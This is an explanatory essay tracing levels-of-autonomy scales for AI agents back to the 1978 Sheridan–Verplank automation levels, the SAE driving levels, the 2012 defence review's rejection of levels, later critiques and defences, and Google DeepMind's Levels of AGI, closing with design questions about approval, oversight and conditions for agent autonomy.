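# Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents and Their Origin in Levels of Automation

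## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the scales that followed it

A level of autonomy is a step on an ordered scale that describes how much an AI agent does without its user. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools, such as a code runner or a web browser, to carry out a request. Researchers, AI companies and risk managers have written many of these scales since 2023. Some use them to choose a design, others to decide what safeguards a system needs. Engineers worked with levels of automation for decades, first in underwater robots and later in aircraft and cars, before anyone applied them to language models.

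The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a person used to carry out. A level of automation is a step on an ordered scale describing how much of a task the machine does and how much the person does. An AI agent's autonomy is the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, distinct from capability, which is how well a system can perform tasks regardless of how much freedom people give it. A chess program that could beat any grandmaster but offers a move only when the player asks for a hint has high capability and little autonomy, while a simple thermostat has little capability and high autonomy.

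The everyday word "autonomy" is looser than this. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate two senses of it: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to cope without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A Roomba is self-sufficient at vacuuming a room. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly.

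Scales of this kind are usually ordinal, which means their steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. Level 6 means more automation than level 3, but it does not mean twice as much. The step from 3 to 4 may be trivial, while the step from 5 to 6 changes somebody's job.

### Dividing the work before there were levels

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) date research on it to 1951, when Paul Fitts drew up a list of 11 statements. Six were about things people did better than the machines of the day, such as improvising and reasoning inductively. The other five were about things machines did better, such as doing repetitive work and responding quickly to a control signal.

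A list like that encourages designers to assign each function to either a person or a machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the traditional ways to decide: give each function to whichever is better at it, automate whatever technology allows and leave people the rest, or choose whichever is cheaper. Each method assigns the function permanently. Inagaki's counterexample is an airliner flight, which no permanent assignment would suit. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may hand vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

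Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, contrast the older binary allocations, which gave a task to either the human or the machine, with intermediate levels of automation. Researchers had proposed these levels to keep the operator involved, hoping to preserve the operator's situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

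### The undersea problem

Most later authors start from a scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory on how people should control machines that search the seabed and recover and handle objects there. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm with its own sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the MIT research, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was developing its own undersea manipulator.

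The existing options for underwater work all had serious drawbacks. Divers were near their depth limit, and going deeper risked their lives. A crewed submersible needed a pressure hull and life support, which made it expensive. A teleoperator avoided both problems, but its mechanical hand was clumsy, its camera showed little in murky water, and signals between it and its operator could be delayed. A robot without an operator would have avoided the delay. Johnson and colleagues recount that Sheridan and Verplank considered this option and concluded that neither the devices nor the understanding needed to build them existed yet.

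Sheridan and Verplank (1978) looked for partial automation, and they paired their levels with a second idea, supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and motors. The paper compares the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff.

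One example is SUPERMAN, a manipulator controller that T. L. Brooks, a student at the MIT laboratory, was building in the late 1970s. The operator chose a task and programmed it by pressing dedicated buttons, and the computer then carried it out. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the mechanical hand on the nut and recorded the position, then recorded a half-turn, then told the arm to pull. The computer repeated the sequence until the arm met less than a set force, which meant the nut was free. The operator could stop the arm at any moment with a button, or take over by pulling on the control stick.

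### Ten levels, in two versions

The ten levels exist in two versions, and people often cite one under the name of the other. The table paraphrases both. The 1978 column follows a summary in The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), except at level 6, which follows the excerpt from the original that Johnson and colleagues reproduce. The other column follows the short list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

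| Level | Original of 1978 | Short list of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task. | The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action. |
| 2 | The computer helps by providing options. | The computer offers a complete set of options. |
| 3 | The computer provides options and suggests one. | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person chooses whether to perform it. | The computer suggests one option. |
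| 5 | The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then tells the person what it did. | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
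| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only on request. | The computer acts and informs the person only on request. |
| 9 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person. | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to. |
| 10 | The computer acts and decides what to tell the person, and whether to tell the person anything. | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person. |

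The two columns do not line up exactly. Narrowing the options to a few is level 3 in the short list of 2000 but has no separate row in the 1978 original. A computer that suggests one option is at level 3 in 1978 and level 4 in 2000, so "level 3" is ambiguous unless the author names the version. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study in information extraction, describes the lowest levels of the original, including level 1, as those where the person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. That fits a teleoperator, whose operator always needs some machine at the far end.

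The bigger difference is in the layout. The original table ran to three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, one column described the interaction, a second listed what the human does, and a third listed what the computer does, with arrows between the last two showing which step led to which. Sheridan and Verplank filled the columns from a small set of behaviours: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling. At level 1 the human gets the options, selects an action and starts it. At higher levels these steps move to the computer's column, and requests and approvals appear in the human's. The table's title limited it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step", so it rated individual choices rather than whole missions.

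Level 6 loses the most meaning in the shorter list of 2000. In the 1978 wording, the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 wording, it allows the human a restricted time to veto before it acts. In both, the machine will go ahead unless somebody objects, but the 1978 wording also requires that the machine tell the person and that the person have enough time. The 2000 wording only implies that the machine tells the person, and it limits the person's time instead of guaranteeing enough of it. Suppose a robot arm will cut a cable in ten seconds, and the countdown runs on a screen that the operator has no reason to look at. That arrangement meets the 2000 definition of level 6 but not the 1978 one.

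The short list also dropped the columns. Johnson and colleagues give an illustrative version of level 6, with a reporting step borrowed from level 8, in which the human and the computer take turns. The human requests options and the computer gets them; the human asks for a selection and the computer makes one; the human approves and the computer starts; the human can then ask what happened and the computer reports it. The human takes four of these eight steps, but the short list keeps only one line, about what the computer does.

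The short list still became the more widely used version, probably because it fits on a slide. The 2000 paper made it famous, but the wording is older. Inagaki reprints a nearly identical list and credits it to a book that Sheridan published in 1992. Writers usually cite the 2000 paper for the list but often still name it after Sheridan and Verplank, who published the 1978 scale. For example, Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, prints the short list as the Sheridan-Verplank levels and gives the 2000 paper as its source.

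Researchers still use the list to classify real systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software that helps people explore data through charts, where both the person and the program can take the initiative. The reviewers found systems at only five of the ten levels. At the highest of these, the system acts by itself and then informs the person. They also found that researchers had explored the higher levels less.

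### Four stages, each with its own level

The list was only part of the 2000 paper, in which Parasuraman and colleagues sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their model divides a task into four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by four levels instead of one.

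The list's wording is about choosing and acting, so it has to be adapted somewhat to cover the first two stages. Inagaki gives examples of what levels could mean there. At the lowest level of the acquisition stage, a person collects all the information by hand. Radar and sonar, which collect information and show it on a screen, rank above that, followed by displays that highlight the important items and then filters that hold some items back. Filtering can be a strong form of automation. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, some airliners keep the fire bell silent until the aircraft has reached a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a set time has passed, to avoid distracting the pilots. For the analysis stage, Inagaki's example is a laptop that predicts how long its battery will last.

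Collision avoidance in airliners separates decision from action. The system picks a manoeuvre and announces it ("climb, climb, climb"), but it cannot move the aircraft itself. The pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, though they may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4.

A crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much the last stage can matter. The crew of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a terrain warning, but they had extended the speed brake earlier for a descent and did not stow it. Everything after the warning was manual, and Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically when the pilots applied full thrust could have prevented the crash. Later systems automate more of this stage. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) puts automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes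 control if the pilot does not, at level 7.

The same paper also describes REsCUE, an AI system that helps executive coaches by detecting and pointing out unusual behaviour in the person being coached. Its designers rate it at level 10 for acquiring and analysing information but at level 1 for decision and action, because the coach alone works out what a cue means and what to ask next. They justify the split by weighing how well people perform each function against how reliable the automation is and how serious a mistake would be. A single rating of 10 or 1 would fit only two of the four functions, and an average would fit none.

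An email assistant, for example, might read all incoming mail, sort it by urgency, draft replies, and send each one only when the user clicks to approve it.

- **Acquiring information.** The assistant fetches every message without asking. If it lists the junk it has set aside, it is near level 7, since it acts and then informs. If it drops junk silently, it is at level 9 or 10.
- **Analysing it.** It decides alone which messages are urgent. The user can ask for the reason behind a label but gets none otherwise, so level 8 is about right.
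- **Selecting a decision.** It proposes one draft for each message, which is level 4. With three drafts to choose from it would be at level 3.
- **Carrying out the action.** It sends on approval, so level 5.

The click at the end answers a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. Such an assistant asks before sending a reply, so most users would say that it "asks first", but it sorts messages without asking. Wrongly filing a message as junk can harm the user as much as sending a bad reply.

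If one setting is changed so that each draft goes out after thirty seconds unless the user cancels, the action stage moves from level 5 to level 6 and the other stages stay the same. This matches level 6 of the 1978 scale only if the user sees the notice in time to cancel. For a user who is asleep or in a meeting, and so sees the notice only after the draft has gone out, it is in effect level 7.

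### The driving levels

Car makers and regulators needed a less abstract scale. SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016, numbered from 0 to 5. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and physical machinery, summarises the progression as starting with assistance such as adaptive cruise control, followed by partial automation of steering and speed under continuous human supervision, and then by systems that handle all the driving in defined scenarios and return control when a human has to step in. The table sets out the levels by duty.

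| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | The person, when the system asks | Limited |
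| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a human driver could manage |

A car at level 2 or level 3 may steer itself down a motorway for an hour, and a passenger would see no difference. The levels differ in who monitors the road and how the person comes to take over. At level 2 the person behind the wheel must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person may attend to something else but must be ready to drive when the system signals. At level 4 the person no longer has to be ready. If they do not respond, or if nobody is in the driver's seat, the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

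The last column has no counterpart in the scale of 1978. It gives what the standard calls the operational design domain, the conditions in which the maker designed the system to work, such as on certain roads, below a certain speed, in dry weather. Levels 4 and 5 divide the work between person and machine in the same way and differ only in this domain. A driverless taxi that serves one mapped city is at level 4 however well it drives, because it cannot go everywhere.

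Inagaki's distinction between sharing and trading control helps compare the two kinds of scale. People and computers share control when they work on one function at the same time, and trade it when responsibility passes between them. On the driving scale, control is shared at Levels 1 and 2 and traded at Level 3, with a rule about who must take the car back. The ten levels, which Sheridan and Verplank wrote for one decisive step, do not cover a handover partway through a job.

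People who write scales for AI often start from the driving levels, probably because there are only six, they have short names, and many readers know them from news about self-driving cars. The levels also settle when the person may stop watching, a practical question that makers and users of AI agents share with car makers. A maker can assign an SAE level from the design, without scoring the feature on a driving test, because the level records what the maker intends the feature to do and what it expects of the driver. Google DeepMind made the comparison explicit in 2023, when it hoped that its framework of autonomy levels for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would be useful in the way the driving levels are. By then a US defence review had rejected levels of autonomy as a guide to design.

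The domain is the part of J3016 that takes the most work to adapt to AI agents. A car maker can write "motorways, dry weather, under 60 kilometres an hour" and a sensor can check most of it. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be one repository, no access to payment systems, and tests that must pass before anything goes live. Somebody has to write these conditions for each deployment. Without them, a level 4 agent would lack the limits that separate level 4 from level 5 in a car.

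## The 2012 defence review that rejected levels of autonomy

By 2012 the US armed services had spent considerable time and money defining levels of autonomy for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. That year, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* advised the Pentagon to abandon these levels. A task force of engineers, academics and retired senior officers wrote the report for the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice.

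In March 2010 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the task force to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, identify what stood in the way, anticipate weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and produce a roadmap. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the work. The other members came from universities, the military research agency DARPA and contractors such as Northrop Grumman, and included two retired generals and a retired admiral.

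The task force heard two dozen briefings from all four services and from manufacturers such as Boeing and General Atomics. Several briefers presented long-range plans, including an Air Force plan for uncrewed aircraft through 2047. The task force concluded that the services were underusing automation that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing.

The task force defined autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action run automatically, or govern itself within programmed limits. Autonomy in this sense belongs to single functions that people hand to a machine, whereas for AI agents the word usually describes the whole agent.

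### Why the task force gave up on levels

The task force rejected levels mainly because a mission consists of many functions, some running at once and others in turn, and each may divide the work between person and machine differently. For example, a drone might fly between waypoints by itself while one person studies its video and another waits to land it by hand. On the ten-level list of 2000, its navigation might be at level 7 and its landing at level 1, so a single level for the whole drone would be wrong about most of what it does. The division of work changes again if the radio link fails and the drone flies home without instructions.

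The task force blamed people's misreading of Sheridan's levels more than the levels themselves. It wrote that the levels gave people a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Planners had taken them to mean that a computer takes over a complete task, that a vehicle works at one level throughout, and that each level is harder to build than the one below. The title of the 1978 table supports the task force's interpretation, since it limits the table to a single decisive step.

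The misreading mattered because the services were using the levels as milestones. If a programme has to reach level 6 by a certain year, its engineers can meet the target by adding a computer function, even if the crew gets no more done. The task force argued that such targets produce brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but need extra people when conditions change.

The review reported that planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols going, but demand grew to 85, around the clock, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support one patrol. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures show that an uncrewed aircraft can need a large crew on the ground, but not that levels of autonomy were the cause. The task force had no comparison with programmes that did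 not use levels, and it also blamed the rush to get drones into combat.

The review also argued that talk of levels fed commanders' fear of machines that nobody controls, when people supervise every system to some degree. It stated that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers ...".

In place of levels the task force proposed examining each design from three sides. Designers would consider:

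- everyone who uses the system, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander;
- how the division of work changes between the start of a mission and its end;
- what they give up for each gain, for example when software that performs best in familiar conditions copes badly with surprises.

The advice had some effect. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing to industry, opened with the board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework.

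The task force still kept one idea from the levels, that autonomy can be ordered along a single line. It described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under loose supervision, but objected to dividing that continuum into steps and placing whole vehicles on them. A year later, four researchers objected to ordering autonomy along a single line at all.

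### Two dimensions instead of one

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) starts from the defence review. David Woods, one of the four writers, had served on the task force, so the essay extends the review's case and is not independent support for it.

They argue that autonomy has at least two dimensions, self-sufficiency (coping without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control), and that neither guarantees the other. A diagram in the essay puts one dimension on each axis and a typical problem in each corner.

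| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine with little ability and little freedom to act is a burden, because people have to do or direct nearly everything. Designers usually want to reduce that burden by making the machine more capable and then giving it more freedom. Giving it more freedom than its abilities justify leads to over-trust, while improving its abilities but keeping tight control leads to under-reliance.

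NASA's early Mars rovers are the essay's example of under-reliance. NASA let the rovers do less by themselves than they could, because a failure would have had such serious consequences. Whether NASA was too cautious depends on those consequences and on the rovers' competence, but the diagram has no axis for consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge, though, that people commonly limit a machine's freedom where errors could be disastrous.

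A machine in the top right corner is both capable and free, but the people around it may not understand what it is doing. Woods calls this "strong silent automation". Nobody can tell why the machine is doing something or when it will finish, and it may not respond when somebody tries to redirect it. Even when a machine's freedom keeps pace with its ability, people still need to be able to observe and predict what it does.

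The diagram shows a gap in the ten-level scale, which measures how much freedom an agent has but not whether its abilities justify that freedom. If a company stops requiring approval for a coding agent's changes and asks only for a report afterwards, the agent moves from level 5 to level 7. This corrects under-reliance if the agent was reliable and over-supervised, but creates over-trust if it was making mistakes that reviewers caught.

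This is a strong objection to using a level as a measure of progress. It is a weaker objection to using a level only to describe how much freedom a machine has, because a scale can describe freedom accurately without measuring competence.

### Seven further reasons

Bradshaw and colleagues add seven more reasons against levels, each in a few sentences. Some apply to any ordered scale, while others apply only when people use one carelessly.

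People who use levels tend to treat different kinds of work as equivalent, putting reasoning, deciding and acting on one list, along with performing a task and coordinating with a team. This encourages the belief that a machine can replace a person at one activity and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In practice, a person with a household robot still has a role, which now includes setting goals and checking progress. An ordered list doesn't imply simple substitution, so that belief comes from careless use. Mixing functions, however, is a fault in any single scale. Parasuraman and colleagues had partly fixed this in 2000 by giving each of four stages its own level, but their model has no stage for coordination.

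**The order is not consistent.** It is not always clear which of two arrangements is "higher". This is the most damaging of the seven objections, and it applies to the ten-level list. The steps up to level 6 mostly change who chooses and who approves, while the steps from 7 to 9 change how much the computer tells the person. Suppose one agent asks before every payment but never reports whether the payment went through, and another pays without asking but always reports. The first gives its user more control beforehand and the second gives more information afterwards, so no fact about them settles which has more autonomy overall. The objection applies to every scale whose steps change more than one thing, but not to a scale that varies one thing throughout. It applies to the driving levels because the step from 4 to 5, unlike the earlier steps, changes only the conditions in which the car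 can drive itself.

**Autonomy depends on context.** A thermostat works by itself in a house but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A level of autonomy therefore means little unless the conditions are given too. Stating the conditions along with the level, as car makers do, largely answers this objection.

**Levels encourage oversimplified thinking.** For example, they make it easy to see simultaneous activities as a sequence. Careful readers could avoid this by rating the activities separately, but the defence review found entire services making this kind of mistake. Because trained professionals regularly misuse the levels, they have a practical fault even if their definition is sound.

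**Levels leave out teamwork.** Many hard design problems concern how people and machines support each other's work, and no scale of who does what, however careful, helps solve them. This is an objection to levels only when someone presents them as a complete design method.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels are not centred on people, because designers have to add separately that technology must be usable, useful, understandable and observable. This is the weakest of their reasons. Engineers specify an engine's power separately from the dashboard's legibility, and that does not make horsepower a bad measure.

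**Levels give designers too little guidance.** A designer who has studied how people think and work still has to turn the findings into software, and a list of levels does not help with that. Any ordinal scale has this limit, because ranking ten arrangements does not by itself give a reason to choose the fourth or the seventh.

### The defence of levels in 2018

Supporters of levels replied at length six years after the defence review. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018) introduced the March issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, in which David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, defended levels and other specialists commented. Kaber began by conceding many points. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his list of known criticisms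 included the failure of levels to identify who is responsible for the outcome.

Kaber's remedy was more detailed levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he uses the driving levels to explain that designers should spell out how each level affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

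The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises the case Kaber and Mica Endsley made for levels. They argued that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects people. In their view, a system's level can also change during the work, and levels describe choices that designers must make anyway, such as whether a system will suggest, ask or act. The committee wrote that Kaber and Endsley had refuted the critics, but Endsley chaired the committee, as a talk by Roth on the study's findings shows.

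The best answer to the defence review is that the level of autonomy can change during the work. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley presents a grid with functions such as guidance, object recognition and targeting on one side, and levels from fully manual to full autonomy on the other. Each function has its own level, which can change as needed. Automatic ground collision avoidance in US fighters already works this way.

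A grid like this also addresses much of what Bradshaw and colleagues wrote about differing functions, context and simultaneous activity. It drops the idea that a whole system has one level, which the task force most wanted the Pentagon to abandon.

The inconsistent order is harder to repair. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of his model and elaborating others can address some concerns about using it in design. The model combines stages and levels into an overall degree of automation. This works well for comparing two systems when one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. But one system might gather and analyse all the information and leave the decision to a person, while another decides and acts on information that a person has gathered. Ranking these two requires deciding how much each stage counts, and people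 may reasonably disagree about that.

Defenders of levels conceded part of the criticism about teamwork. According to Kaber's summary, Christopher Miller accepted that dividing a complicated problem into levels can reveal some causal links between automation and human performance, but thought that it misses details designers need, such as how person and machine come to share an understanding of the task. Endsley kept levels but made them one factor in a larger model, alongside interface design. Researchers have used levels mainly to study how automation affects the people who work with it, including whether they lose track of what is going on, which answers the charge that levels are not centred on people.

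### Simple terms for complicated systems

The remaining defence is practical. Kaber argued that levels should be kept as a guide for designers because they are handy and nobody has a suitable replacement ready. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons in their commentary in the same issue, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They question how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and complain that most of the experiments behind its predictions tested students on laboratory tasks. They also see no reason to keep a failing theory until a better one arrives, because keeping it discourages the search. They call levels a 65-year-old infant, but they count from Fitts's list of 1951, and levels themselves were only 40 years old at the time.

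The review's best evidence comes from industries that tried levels and dropped them. Several airlines first defined rigid levels of flight-deck automation, then rewrote their policies because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. Three such features give eight combinations of on and off. "All off" is the lowest level and "all on" the highest, but the other six have no obvious order.

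A second, more anecdotal case comes from oil drilling. A technical group on drilling automation had discussed levels over five or six meetings. Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger then asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Kaber could cite car makers, who had adopted the driving levels. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the standard is tidy partly because it excludes features such as automatic emergency braking.

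They also point out that adding separate levels for every stage, function and situation makes the description more accurate, but could produce an account of one system at a time, with no general predictions that a designer could apply to the next. These repairs also take away the main advantage of levels, which is that they are easy to remember. A grid of functions, levels and phases leaves out less than six named steps do, but few people could quote it in a meeting. Anyone who designs a scale has to choose between making it complete and making it easy to remember, and the right choice depends on what the scale is for.

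By 2019 Kaber recommended the original levels only for the concept stage of a project, when a team lists possible ways to divide the work and roughly estimates how each would turn out. For detailed design he suggested his more descriptive levels, together with several methods from the critics. Mary Cummings, another commentator, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems.

Kaber's narrower use seems about right. A team deciding whether new software should suggest, ask or act needs short words for the options, and levels supply them. *Designing by Degree*, a recent conference paper, likewise treats levels as a shared language for designers of human-automation teams, but warns that many existing scales fit poorly with the decision-making models they use. Levels have not proved useful as milestones for whole systems or reliable as predictors of how people will perform in complicated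 work.

### Tests for a scale of agent autonomy

The argument yields six questions to put to any scale for AI agents.

- **Does a level apply to one function or to the whole agent?** An agent that searches the web freely but asks before it buys anything has no single level that fits both.
- **Does every step up change the same thing?** If some steps change who approves an action and others change what the agent reports, there will be agents that fit two levels at once.
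- **Is freedom separate from competence?** A level that mixes the two hides both over-trust and under-reliance.
- **Does the level come with conditions?** These include the tools and tasks it covers, and what happens when the situation changes halfway through.
- **Can the person see what the agent is doing and step in?** Two agents may need equally little approval and differ completely in this.
- **What decision depends on the level?** A rough scale will do for discussing options. One that people use to set safeguards, or to predict how well somebody will supervise, needs evidence that its levels make a difference.

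## Google DeepMind's autonomy levels for artificial general intelligence

In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper with two scales for AI, one for how capable a system is and one for how people and AI divide the work. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), but later writers usually cite it as "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

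The main scale compares a system's performance with that of people. An Emerging system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The scale also separates Narrow systems, which handle a defined set of tasks, from General ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is Superhuman but Narrow. In September 2023 the Google DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

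The capability scale measures what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Autonomy depends on how people use the system, so it has a separate scale.

### Six levels, from no AI to agent

The table paraphrases the autonomy scale. "Possible" and "likely" show how capable AI would have to be for people to successfully adopt each way of working. The table uses "Exceptional" for the level named "Virtuoso" until 2025.

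| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | The person does everything. | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | No AI | Those that exist already |
| 1, tool | The person fully controls the task and uses AI for mundane parts. | Search engine; grammar checker; app that translates a sign | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
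| 2, consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it. | Summarising documents; generating code; recommending entertainment | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3, collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks. | Training at chess with a chess program; socialising with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, as in one-sided relationships; rapid social change |
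| 4, expert | The AI leads; the person gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks. | Advancing scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Widespread ennui; mass job losses; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5, agent | The AI is fully autonomous. | Autonomous personal assistants ("not yet unlocked") | Likely: Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

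Morris and colleagues want people to keep Level 0 as an option no matter how good AI becomes. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, learners would need ordinary cars for lessons and driving tests, enthusiasts would want them for pleasure, and someone might have to drive when the sensors failed.

The last column lists example risks without estimating how likely they are, so it gives a company little help in choosing safeguards. Some of these risks could also appear at other levels. The table lists over-trust at Level 2, but people can over-trust a Level 5 assistant as easily as a Level 2 consultant. It lists misalignment, where an AI pursues goals that people did not intend, only at Level 5.

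### What it means to unlock a level

"Levels of AGI" states that capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Better AI makes more autonomy levels available, and designers and users choose among them, with safety as one consideration. For example, a company with an Expert AGI could choose to use it only to check grammar.

The table is therefore partly a forecast, and it lists a higher performance level for Narrow systems than for General ones at the same level of autonomy. For example, AI is likely to act as a consultant with Expert Narrow AI, but also with AGI that is only Emerging. "Levels of AGI" attributes this difference to the uneven development of general systems. A system that is Emerging overall may already be Competent or Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those tasks.

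In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure at ExxonMobil in which capability alone does not determine an agent's autonomy. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then weigh the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it, and may settle on a lower level. They applied the procedure to a data engineering agent already in use at the company.

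Some critics think AI should never be given the top level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people cede more control with every increase in autonomy, however capable the system is.

The other half of the claim, that more autonomy requires more capability, is weaker. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy and capability need not be closely linked. A fairly limited agent can work alone if its task is simple enough.

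Two examples from the DeepMind paper support this objection. The paper lists toxicity detectors, which identify abusive comments, as Competent Narrow AI. A website could let one hide comments all day on its own, and the words "fully autonomous AI" don't rule that out, but the paper pairs Level 5 only with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. The paper would probably also class a fully self-driving car as Superhuman Narrow AI, but the Level 5 row includes no Narrow AI.

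Zheng and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They treat capability as an upper limit on autonomy, yet they accept that an organisation may give a less capable system more freedom within a tightly limited scope. Both can be true if people judge capability separately for each task. A toxicity detector, for example, may be good enough to hide comments but unsuitable for other tasks. On that reading, a system's overall rating on the path to AGI matters much less, and each level would need a statement of the tasks and conditions it covers. Car makers provide this information, but the DeepMind table does not include it.

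### Naming the AI's role

Morris and colleagues call the scales of Sheridan and his co-authors computer-centric because those scales describe how much control a designer gives up to computers. They write that their own levels instead describe styles of interaction between people and AI. They cite Shneiderman's view that a system can have both a high level of automation and a high level of human control.

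The criticism fits the short list from 2000 better than the 1978 original, which had a column for what the human does. It also seems inconsistent with the new labels, since "tool", "consultant", "collaborator", "expert" and "agent" are all roles for the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, accordingly classes DeepMind's scale as one of the agent's role and contrasts it with a later scale that names the user's role.

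The definitions have changed more than the labels suggest. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale rates one decision at a time, whereas the DeepMind scale rates a whole working relationship. Some of these relationships involve nothing to approve, such as a conversation with an AI character, which would be hard to place on the older scale. The DeepMind scale also shows who takes the initiative. A consultant waits for a person to call on it, a collaborator helps to set the goals, and at Level 4 the AI leads.

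The DeepMind scale gives less detail about control than the list of 2000. Suppose two coding agents each plan and carry out a whole job with occasional feedback from the user. One needs approval for every command, while the other runs its commands and reports them afterwards. The first is at level 5 on the list of 2000 and the second is at level 7. Both fit Level 4 on the DeepMind scale, although only the first lets the user stop a bad command before it runs.

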